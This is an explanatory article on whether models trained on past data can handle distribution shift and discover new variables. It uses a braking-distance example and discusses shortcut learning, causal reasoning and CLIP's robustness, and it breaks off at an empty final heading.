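# Whether models that learn patterns from past data can discover new variables, and the problem of out-of-distribution generalisation

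## Shifted data, new objects and new variables

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give right answers on inputs from a different source than its training data. The problem arises wherever people use such models for long, because the model stays fixed while hospitals buy new scanners, cars drive into cities where nobody collected data, and customers change their habits. Much of the research concerns inputs that merely look different. A harder case is when the right answer begins to depend on a quantity that was constant in the training data or was never recorded. Can a system built from past data discover such a quantity, do without it, or at least detect that something is unfamiliar?

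### How training produces features

A supervised model learns from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input x with its answer y: a photograph with the word "cow", say, or a car's speed with the distance it took to stop. A loss function ℓ scores how far the model's answer f(x) lies from y. The designer would like the average loss to be small over every case the model will ever meet. Nobody can compute that average, so, as Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, explain, training lowers the average over the n available examples instead:

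R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it underlies nearly all of modern machine learning.

In a neural network, one part, Φ, computes features from the raw input, and another part, w, uses those features to make a prediction, so that f(x) = w(Φ(x)). Nobody specifies the features in advance. Training adjusts both parts in small steps to lower the average loss, and it keeps features that help to do so, whether or not a person would have chosen them. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) shows the danger with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can lower its training error by computing the colour of the ground. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

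Error on the training examples underestimates error on new ones, because training fitted the model to exactly those examples. Developers therefore set some data aside and measure the error there. If the held-out examples come from the training distribution (the frequencies with which inputs and answers occur in the training data), this gives a fair estimate of the error on further examples of the same kind. The guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of examples. The held-out cows stand on grass too, so a model that relies on ground colour still does well on them.

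*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example of training data that fit two different rules. The model receives a graph (points joined by lines) with two marked points. In every positive training example, the points form one ring, with the marked points exactly opposite each other. In every negative example, they form two separate rings, with one marked point in each. The intended rule, "the marked points are opposite", and the rule "the marked points are connected" both classify all of these examples correctly. More examples of the same kind would not separate the two rules, but a ring with its marked points side by side does, because those points are connected without being opposite. The connection rule is also usually the simpler one, so a learner that favours short explanations will tend to choose it.

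Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, puts the general point as an equation. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution that the model meets in use. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

where R is the average loss under each distribution and Δ is the price of moving from P to Q. Held-out data measure R_P and leave Δ open. Without some assumption that ties Q to P, a predictor can be perfect on everything the source supplied and arbitrary everywhere else. None of this means that Δ must be large. It means that the reason for expecting a small Δ has to come from a known connection between the old source and the new one, and a held-out score of 99% is not such a connection.

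### Covariate, semantic and concept shift

Write P(X) for the frequencies with which inputs occur and P(Y|X) for the rule that links an input to its answer.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different or come in different proportions, so P(X) changes, but the rule linking inputs to outputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. The night pictures differ in contrast and brightness, but the same objects still count as pedestrians.

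Semantic shift brings in a class that was absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the bicycle as its example of an unknown category. A detector that can only output "car", "lorry" or "pedestrian" cannot label a bicycle correctly, however clear the picture.

In concept shift, the rule linking inputs to correct outputs changes. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and then imported to the UK. They class this as covariate shift because the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. But the move also changes a rule, since given the same image of an empty two-way road, the car should use the right-hand lane in the US and the left-hand lane in the UK.

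The names for these shifts vary between papers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes, as above, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a changed relation between input and answer. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) applies "concept shift" to images from new classes. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues call a change in the environment's physics, such as different gravity, a "semantic anomaly" (*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

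### New values, new combinations and new variables

The three shifts describe what happens to the data, but a small example from physics is more useful for understanding what a model would need to cope with them.

A car of mass m at speed v carries kinetic energy ½mv². When it brakes as hard as its tyres allow on a level road, friction holds it back with a force μmg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the grip between tyre and road. The car stops once friction has used up the kinetic energy, that is, when μmgd = ½mv². The mass cancels, and the braking distance is

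d = v²/(2μg)

The friction coefficient μ is roughly 0.7 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice. The formula leaves out the driver's reaction time. If a firm trains a model on thousands of stops, all on dry roads, with speed as the only input, the model fits d ≈ 0.073v². At 20 m/s it predicts a stopping distance of 29 m. This is correct for a dry road, and the model will also be correct on every held-out dry stop. On ice the car needs 204 m. If a control system used the model's prediction there, the car would start to brake 29 m before a stationary lorry and hit it at about 18.5 m/s.

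Ice is only one way in which a stop can differ from the firm's records. Suppose the records cover speeds from 5 to 30 m/s, and a car now has to stop from 35 m/s on a dry road, which is a new value of a known variable. A model that has learned the square law correctly predicts 89 m. A more flexible curve fitted to the same data may depart from that law just above 30 m/s.

Experiments suggest that networks often do depart from the pattern outside their training range. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) tested vision models on values of a factor outside that range, and found that their answers shifted towards the training average. Image generators in 2026 still show a similar limit. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a model trained on circles of radius 5 to 20 succeeded from radius 3 to 24. One trained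 on radii 9 to 16 succeeded from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32. These were single runs, but the limits clearly moved with the training range. Circles much larger than any in training came out rather square.

A new combination of known values raises a different difficulty. Suppose that the firm also records grip, and that its drivers have crossed ice only at 10 m/s. The records then hold dry stops from 10 m/s (7 m) and 20 m/s (29 m), and icy stops from 10 m/s (51 m), but no icy stops from 20 m/s. A model that treats the effects of speed and ice as additive adds 44 m for ice at any speed, and so predicts 73 m for ice at 20 m/s. A model that treats the effects as multiplicative predicts 204 m. Both models fit the recorded figures perfectly, so their training error is the same. Which one a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to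 prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Ilievski and colleagues report that statistical methods have long struggled with novel combinations of known components. They add that deep learning has made significant progress here, typically where designers built the structure of the domain into the system, but that most of the results are empirical and success is hard to predict.

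For the firm whose records hold only dry stops, ice makes grip a new variable, meaning one that matters now but was constant, unmeasured or irrelevant to the training task. If the firm plots its dry stops on a sheet of paper, with speed along the bottom and stopping distance up the side, interpolation fills the gaps between the points and extrapolation goes past the last one. The icy stops lie off the sheet because grip needs a third axis. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) proposes the word "hyperpolation" for generalising into new dimensions in this way.

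The reason a variable is missing matters. For the dry-road firm, μ is constant. For a firm whose cars brake in all weathers but log only speed, μ varies but is unmeasured. That firm's data at least show a sign of the missing variable, since stopping distances from 20 m/s range from 29 m to 204 m. If half of the stops happened on ice and the loss is the squared error, ERM predicts the average, about 117 m, which is wrong for both surfaces. A camera system that only has to find lane markings need not compute a feature for frost, even if frost appears in many of its pictures, because frost was irrelevant to the answer.

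Researchers can simulate a change in friction. *ODRL* (2024), a set of tests for simulated robots, sets friction in the target environment to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its level in the source environment. That range includes the sevenfold drop from dry road to ice. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the environment changes in the middle of a run. From then on, the software enlarges every change in the robot's state by a constant factor, as an abrupt change in mass, friction or motor strength might.

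Whether a shift is a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on the model's inputs. If speed is the only input, ice causes a concept shift, because the braking distance at 20 m/s rises from 29 m to 204 m. If the model also receives data from a grip sensor, the same event is a covariate shift, because the rule d = v²/(2μg) still holds and only the inputs have moved to values that training did not cover. A change in the rule can therefore be a sign of an unrecorded variable, such as "country" in the case of the imported car.

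A new object may require a new variable or only a new combination of existing ones. A detector that already computes features for wheels, metal tubes and riders may be able to represent a bicycle by combining them. But for an approaching car, the main difference between a cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size and colour is their weight, and a model that learned only from pictures of cars and people may have no feature for weight.

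### Answering, noticing and explaining

A claim that a model "handles" new situations can refer to three different achievements, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

They may mean that it answers correctly despite the change, which is out-of-distribution generalisation in the strict sense. Arjovsky measures this by the worst case, the highest average loss in any environment where the model might have to work. Someone has to specify those environments. If they include roads with μ arbitrarily close to zero, the braking distance has no upper limit and no car can pass. A model can also answer correctly without explaining the change. A car that measures its own deceleration a in the first instant of braking can compute d = v²/(2a) and be right on both asphalt and ice, even if its software contains nothing about why a has dropped.

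Out-of-distribution detection flags unfamiliar inputs so that nobody relies on the model's answer. A detector doesn't need to know the braking distance on ice, but it has to raise the alarm early enough for a fallback. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a car that parks itself at the side of the road. Engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is meant to operate, but Hodge and colleagues point out that its boundary doesn't coincide with the limits of the model's knowledge. For a European car, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain and a rare European sign with only a few training pictures lies inside it, but the model may fail on both. The dry-road model's failure on ice is harder to detect because its input is simply "20 m/s", a number it has processed many times, so nothing seems unusual until the car fails to slow down.

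Forming the variable that explains the change requires more than either. A system that arrives at the friction coefficient μ, under any name, can use it for questions outside its training. For example, grip also limits cornering speed. The highest safe speed on a bend of radius r is √(μgr), so on a 40 m bend it falls from 16.6 m/s on a dry road to 6.3 m/s on ice. The car that only measures its deceleration has the number needed to calculate this limit, but nothing connects that number to steering. In 2024, Ilievski and colleagues listed discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations among the significant unsolved challenges of machine learning.

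Researchers can agree on all of this and still disagree about how much past data can help a car that meets ice. Some hold that records in which a quantity never varied carry no information about its effect, so the variable has to come from an experiment, a new sensor or somebody's theory. Others expect the difficulty to shrink with scale, because a large enough collection of text, images and recordings will already cover ice, friction and most other things. Researchers who study invariance look for features whose relation to the answer has held across several environments, in the hope that a model using only those features will stay accurate when everything else changes. A fourth group thinks that machines can learn new variables, provided that people build methods for that purpose rather than rely on ordinary training. Many safety engineers would settle for a car that can detect unfamiliar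 conditions and slow down or hand over control in time, even if it has no model of ice.

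## The view that past data cannot supply a variable they never varied

The sceptical case rests on the firm's records more than on its model. Every stop in them happened on a dry road, where μ = 0.7 and 2μg comes to 13.7. The formula d = v²/13.7 therefore fits the records perfectly, and so does the true law, d = v²/(2μg). So does every other member of the family

d = (v²/13.7) × (μ/0.7)ᵏ

in which k can be any number. On a dry road μ/0.7 is 1, and 1 to any power is still 1, so the value of k makes no difference to any stop on file. On ice, where μ = 0.1, it makes an enormous difference.

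| Value of k | Distance from 20 m/s, dry road | Distance from 20 m/s, ice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ice shortens the stop) | 29 m | 4 m |
| 0 (grip has no effect) | 29 m | 29 m |
| −1 (the true law) | 29 m | 204 m |
| −2 | 29 m | 1,427 m |

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if one value of it fits the data better than any other. Dry stops don't identify k, and a million more of them wouldn't help. A grip sensor wouldn't help either, because it would read 0.7 at every stop. Training can't reach the right value by small steps either, because each step depends on how the error changes when k changes. Here the error doesn't change, so the learner keeps the k it started with.

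D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same gap in a standard model of epidemics. In that model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only that difference, not β or D separately. An illness with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. Yet at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first illness, compared with about 1.5% with the second.

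D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right. The forecasts still diverged depending on the starting value of D used in the fitting, because the number of susceptible people did not vary enough in the early counts. Epidemiologists get round this by using other evidence, such as studies of the virus in individual patients, to roughly estimate D.

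The argument is weaker in practice because few quantities are perfectly constant. Dry roads might range from μ = 0.68 to μ = 0.72, which changes the stopping distance from 20 m/s by 1.7 m. With a grip sensor and enough stops to average out the noise, a learner could measure how distance changes with μ over that range. It would still have to guess how distance changes outside it. A straight line drawn through the dry-road values gives 54 m at μ = 0.1, about a quarter of the true distance.

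### No method wins in every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learning method that picks the right law in every possible world. The version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) assumes that every way of attaching answers to inputs is equally likely. Suppose the question is whether a car stops within 50 m, for ten combinations of speed and surface, and the records cover seven of them. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the other three. If all eight are equally likely, any set of predictions for those three will be wrong half the time on average. With |Y| possible answers, the expected error is (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, the same as for blind guessing, so the known answers don't help predict the missing ones.

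Under that assumption, a world picked at random would almost certainly have no patterns. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and almost all long strings of bits have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The theorem averages over such patternless worlds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical importance depends on which problems the real world contains. If those problems are simple, a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn them.

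A preference for simplicity favours the square law over a wiggly curve, so the firm's model has a fair chance of predicting braking distances at 35 m/s. It doesn't help the model account for changes in grip, because the simplest law that fits the dry stops leaves out μ. Simplicity would favour including friction only if the records also covered other things that friction explains, such as sledges and shoe soles.

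### An easier cue can displace the right one

Even when a quantity varies in the records, a model's predictions may not depend on it, because another quantity is easier to learn and predicts just as well. Suppose the firm adds stops on wet roads, where μ is about 0.4, and logs both the grip and whether the wipers were on. The wipers ran during every wet stop and no dry one, so a model can predict every recorded distance correctly from speed and wiper use alone. On a clear, frosty morning the wipers are off, and such a model predicts the dry-road distance, which is too short for a frosty road.

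*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut" for a rule of this kind, which passes tests on held-out data from the training source but fails elsewhere. The paper demonstrates this with 4,000 simple pictures, half showing a star and half a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter of the picture, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could tell the two apart by shape, position or number of white pixels. A network with three fully connected layers scored 100% on these pictures, but only 51.0%, about chance, on 2,000 new pictures with the shapes placed at random.

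They also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture and then averages the results, so it can hardly use position. It scored 100% on both sets. Every training picture contained information about shape, but this network used it because of an assumption its designers had built in.

The same thing happens with photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Its top classification was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. People tend to classify by shape, and so did the same architecture when trained on restyled versions of the photographs, so the preference for texture came from the data and wasn't a fixed property of the network.

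If several rules fit the data equally well, chance may decide which one a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the computer's random choices during training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

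The low average might only mean that pixelated pictures are hard. But the copies' scores differed even though they had the same design and the same data, so the data evidently did not determine how to treat such pictures. Size helped somewhat. Thirty larger models, which had first learned from a much bigger image collection, averaged 86.2% on the ordinary photographs and 55.5% on the pixelated ones. Compared with the smaller networks, their spread was narrower on pixelated pictures, at 0.8 points, but wider on low-contrast pictures (1.9 points against 0.8).

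These experiments used networks from 2018 and 2020, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The reasoning behind the experiments doesn't depend on the networks' age, though. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that ERM cannot guarantee OOD generalisation, and that a reliable design needs additional information about the task.

### How the sceptics' arguments differ

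Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect, holds that passively recorded data are not enough to answer some questions, even when every variable in them varies. His paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what seeing x tells us about y, written P(y|x). Questions of intervention are about what happens to y if we set x ourselves, written P(y|do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if x had been different, given what did happen. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one, and passive observation supplies only associations, "regardless of how big the data".

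Suppose that half of the days in the braking records are icy, and that drivers take ice at 10 m/s and dry roads at 20 m/s. The firm then records stopping distances of 51 m at 10 m/s and 29 m at 20 m/s, so higher speeds go with shorter stops. If a manager took this for cause and effect and ordered everyone to drive at 20 m/s in all weather, the average stopping distance would rise from 40 m to about 117 m.

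Pearl doesn't think that observation is useless. If an analyst knows that the road surface z influences both speed and distance, and that nothing else does, the formula

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z), summed over all surfaces z,

gives the effect of setting the speed, provided that the records contain each combination of speed and surface. But the knowledge that nothing else influences both has to come from outside the records. In an example with this structure, Pearl notes that the data could neither confirm nor refute the analyst's assumptions.

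Pearl withdrew part of the claim because of ChatGPT. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had overlooked the possibility that when the data are text, they may already contain causal information. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen would have lived if one of them had not fired. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the other shot would have killed the prisoner. Pearl still denied that the program had a causal model, and predicted that it would need the same prompting again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. According to the summary of a later interview on the podcast Making Sense with Sam Harris (2026), *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he still holds that more data and computing power alone won't produce the breakthroughs in causal reasoning he considers necessary.

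His concession matters for the car on ice. Nobody at the firm varied μ, but other people did, and they wrote down what happened. A model trained on their writing has evidence about ice that the firm's records lack.

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to what happens after training, so better records would not satisfy him, though they might satisfy Pearl. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* he describes a trained network as a large curve fitted to data, which works as a kind of database. Its parameters stay fixed after training, while the world keeps changing. The network can cope with what he calls "known unknowns", kinds of variation that the developers anticipated and the training data cover thoroughly, such as camera angles in pictures of pets. He contrasts this with extreme generalisation, the ability to handle a situation unlike any before with little or no new data.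 To land a rocket on the moon, he says, a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people work out the trajectory from physics and succeed within a few attempts. The comparison somewhat understates what people needed, since the physics took centuries of observation and experiment.

Chollet also describes language models as unable to handle anything without a direct equivalent in their training data. This now looks too strong, given that ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. His point about frozen models is harder to dismiss. After a car hits a lorry on ice in the morning, a frozen dry-road model will still predict 29 m in the afternoon. A language model could at least read a report of the accident without any change to its parameters. Chollet answers that it would only be retrieving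 and reapplying a small program memorised in training. Whether that counts as adapting probably depends on how general the memorised programs are.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, emphasizes concepts and whether they carry over to new situations. A child who has slipped on a wet bathroom floor and later treads carefully on a frozen pond has carried something over, although the two surfaces look nothing alike. A model could predict stops on dry surfaces perfectly without having learned anything it could carry over in this way.

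*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) argues that AI predicts from past data, while people can hold a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence and then produce the evidence for it. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch a data-belief asymmetry, and their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly and that the largest flying birds take off with difficulty. He concluded that human flight was impossible. Lord Kelvin, then president of the Royal Society, also thought heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. In 1903 Samuel Langley's attempts failed in front of large audiences, and the New York Times estimated that success would take between one and ten million years of work. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

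Felin and Holweg say that anyone who matched belief to the available evidence would have agreed with LeConte. They admit that they picked an example that suits their argument. Many people have held beliefs that went beyond the evidence and were wrong, and the argument gives no way to tell in advance whether such a belief is right. The argument is still influential in research on business strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a 2026 essay in the journal Strategy Science, cites it when listing causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations.

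### People with the same records

LeConte was a person, but he made much the same mistake as the dry-road model. Every flyer in his sample ran on muscle, so the source of power was constant in his data, as grip is in the firm's, and he drew the natural conclusion from what did vary. Likewise, a physicist given the firm's dry stops as two columns of numbers headed x and y would write y = x²/13.7 and have no reason to add a third variable.

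Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer distinguish the colours.

Some sceptics do blame the network itself. Walid Saba, in BLOG@CACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, argues that neural networks of any size can make no meaningful predictions on OOD inputs, because they compare inputs by similarity and cannot reason with symbolic variables. He contrasts a network that learned arithmetic from examples with a program that contains the rules of addition and multiplication, and so can evaluate any expression. But the program got its rules from a programmer. If those rules had included d = v²/13.7, it would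 calculate the wrong distance on ice, however precise its arithmetic. The convolutional network that recognised stars and moons in new positions also gave right answers outside its training distribution, which should be impossible on Saba's account.

The identifiability argument therefore applies to any learner with the same data. It shows that new evidence or an assumption from elsewhere has to be added to the records, but not who or what must add it. People rarely notice this limit because their experience is hardly ever as narrow as the dry-road model's data; a driver who has never braked on ice, for example, has usually walked on it.

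The sceptics reply, reasonably, that people can go and get the missing evidence. Pearl observes that a child learns the effects of actions by playing with things. Felin and Holweg add that people use theories to choose which experiments to try. A single cautious stop on ice would let the firm work out k, which a million dry stops could not. From 5 m/s the dry-road formula predicts a stopping distance of 1.8 m, but on ice the car takes 12.7 m, seven times as far. Since μ/0.7 is 1/7 on ice, k has to satisfy (1/7)ᵏ = 7, which gives k = −1.

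It settles the matter so neatly only because the family of laws already included μ. An engineer has to suspect that the road surface matters before thinking to test it, and one who hadn't thought of grip might have spent the winter testing cars of different colours. Felin and Holweg quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this difficulty, who wrote that "things are not labeled evidence in nature".

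Machines can run experiments too. Systems that learn by trial and reward already act and observe the results, which Pearl told Mackenzie puts them at "level one and three-fourths" of his hierarchy. He said they can find out which of the moves they have tried works best, but can infer nothing about a move they haven't tried or about two moves in combination. No machine in 2023 could make a small change to its own theory and test the result, he said, but he could see how to build one. He expected general AI to outdo human scientists eventually this way. A car that brakes lightly on an empty stretch of road to measure its grip is also running an experiment, although an engineer chose grip as the variable to measure.

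## The view that broad training leaves little that is new

The firm's braking records contain no ice, but a developer today usually starts from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Its training data probably include photographs of frozen roads, accident reports, physics textbooks and advice for winter drivers. People who expect a lot from broad training can accept that nobody can learn the effect of a quantity from data in which it never varies, but they think hardly anything important stays constant in a large enough collection.

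No collection contains every possible scene, so proponents of this view also rely on models combining familiar parts. Suppose a road scene combines one object from 200, one activity from 50 and one place from 20. That makes 200,000 possible scenes, and 10,000 recorded scenes can cover at most 5% of them. Yet the records may well contain each of the 270 parts many times. A model that has features for the parts and combines them correctly can describe the unrecorded scenes too.

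Ed Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). Few driving records will contain such a scene. But general picture collections contain disco balls and pedestrians, so a broadly trained model may need nothing new to describe it.

### How CLIP learns from captions

The best-known early evidence for this view came from CLIP, a system that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers u, and a second turns text into a list v with the same number of entries. The system treats both lists as vectors and scales them to length 1, so their dot product u·v is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

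According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's own account of the system, each training step sets a puzzle. Given a picture and 32,768 snippets of text, which snippet originally accompanied the picture? CLIP turns its scores into probabilities with the formula

p(text j | picture) = exp(u·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(u·vₖ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the snippets, and τ is a small number that controls how strongly the best match dominates. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the right snippet.

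A network trained only to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories can ignore whatever doesn't help to separate them. CLIP was trained to pick the right caption for an image out of 32,768, which is more demanding because a caption may mention a material, an activity, the weather or the words on a sign. OpenAI found, for example, that CLIP had learned to read text in pictures, which standard ImageNet models don't do.

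The method also lets people name the classes after training. To sort pictures of dogs and cats, a user types "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the sentence whose v fits the picture best. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a picture of a bicycle scores 0.25 with "a photo of a car" and 0.22 with "a photo of a lorry". If those are the only options, CLIP gives "car" a probability of 95%. If the user adds "a photo of a bicycle" and it scores 0.30, that sentence gets 99%. The detector that could only output "car", "lorry" or "pedestrian" would have needed new labelled pictures and more training to recognise bicycles.

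Someone still had to put "bicycle" on the list. A long list largely solves this problem for things that have names, and some novelty detectors use the same comparison to flag pictures that match none of the listed names. But adding a name to the list doesn't give the image network a new feature. If nothing in training led the network to distinguish wet asphalt from black ice, it produces nearly the same u for both, and no choice of words will separate them.

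### CLIP on shifted pictures

OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, although CLIP had not used ImageNet's labelled examples. But on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs of the same categories, ResNet-101 scored 64.3% and CLIP 70.1%. On ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, cartoons and other renditions, ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%.

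OpenAI suggested that models trained on a benchmark resemble students who have revised only from past exam papers. To test this, its researchers used ImageNet's training pictures to fit a new classifier on top of CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other sets of pictures did not improve. The classifier had apparently learned regularities that hold in ImageNet but not elsewhere, much like the shortcuts Geirhos and colleagues described.

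*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts, such as new collections of photographs, but generally not on the other shifts it tested. CLIP's developer, OpenAI, reported that the model classified only 88% of a well-known set of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and attributed this to a lack of such pictures in the training data.

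CLIP also did barely better than guessing when judging how close the nearest car was in a photograph. This distance varies enormously in pictures from the internet, so CLIP can't have failed because the distance stayed constant in training. It probably failed because captions rarely mention distance, so computing it would have done little to help CLIP match pictures to captions. The training task still determines which variables become features, however varied the pictures are.

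### Were the test pictures really unfamiliar?

ResNet-101 had trained almost entirely on photographs, so the drawings, cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R were new to it. The internet has many such images, and CLIP may have done well on ImageNet-R because it had trained on a great many of them.

The training data may have contained near-copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's categories. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the internet. They then took a version of LAION with about 200 million pictures and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar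 to it than the closest ImageNet photograph was. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left a collection that was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

A CLIP model trained on the full collection scored 50.21% on the sketches. One trained from scratch after close matches to the sketches were deleted scored 44.78%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. The close matches therefore explained about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

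The deletions still left many drawings in place. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar sketches of dogs, but the model could still learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove all renditions. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of LAION. They required the classifiers to be right about 98% of the time, so they had to discard a large share of the pictures as doubtful. That left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the photograph tests.

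They trained one CLIP model on the 57 million photographs, and another on the same collection with 16 million of the photographs replaced by an equal number of renditions.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

The two experiments seem to conflict because they removed different things from the training data. The first mostly removed particular combinations, such as sketches of dogs, and CLIP still performed well. The second made style nearly constant, as grip was in the firm's records, and accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Accuracy stayed above the level of guessing, so the model evidently learned something from photographs alone that carries over to drawings. The team also found that models trained on more photographs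 needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on data from the whole internet creates only an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation. This may not matter to someone who only wants to sort cartoons. The model works if its training data include cartoons, and the purpose of collecting broad data is to avoid unfamiliar inputs. The criticism matters more for inputs that are rare on the internet, such as pictures from a new type of sensor, because good results on cartoons give little reason to expect good results on those.

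Both experiments used small models by current standards, and the set of 57 million photographs is a seventh the size of CLIP's original training set. Leaving out renditions reduced performance by about the same amount with 4 million pictures as with 57 million, so the team expects the effect to persist at larger scales. This is hard to check on the largest models, because it would mean removing a whole style from their training data and retraining them.

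### From naming objects to driving

CLIP gives a name to a whole picture, but a self-driving car must also locate the object. An open-vocabulary detector computes a list of numbers for each of many regions in the picture and compares each list with the names that a user has typed. An operator could add "disco ball" to such a detector without collecting and labelling pictures of disco balls on streets. The detector would still depend on features learned from captioned data and on somebody supplying a useful name.

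Some developers build driving models that describe the scene and reason about it before choosing a path. For Olson's pedestrian, such a model might write that a person is carrying a large mirrored ball, that the ball will move with the person, and that its reflections are not lights. None of this needs to appear in any driving record, because people have written widely about balls, mirrors and pedestrians elsewhere. A model that chooses a path directly from pictures has no obvious way to use that writing.

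Words are less useful for quantities, though. A model may correctly write "the road looks icy" whether the friction coefficient μ is 0.3 or 0.1, but from 20 m/s the car needs 68 m to stop in the first case and 204 m in the second. To tell the two apart, the model needs a measurement or a visual feature that varies with grip. The car's path also has to depend on the description. If the driving part of the model was trained on dry roads, the model may describe the ice correctly and still brake only 29 m before the lorry.

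In February 2026, Tech Brew still described rare situations as a barrier to the widespread use of driverless vehicles, and said that even a newly licensed teenager handled them better than the vehicles did. The comparison covers autonomous vehicles in general, so it is weak evidence about models that reason in language. It does suggest that broad training had not yet solved the problem of rare situations in driving.

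### Games with unknown rules

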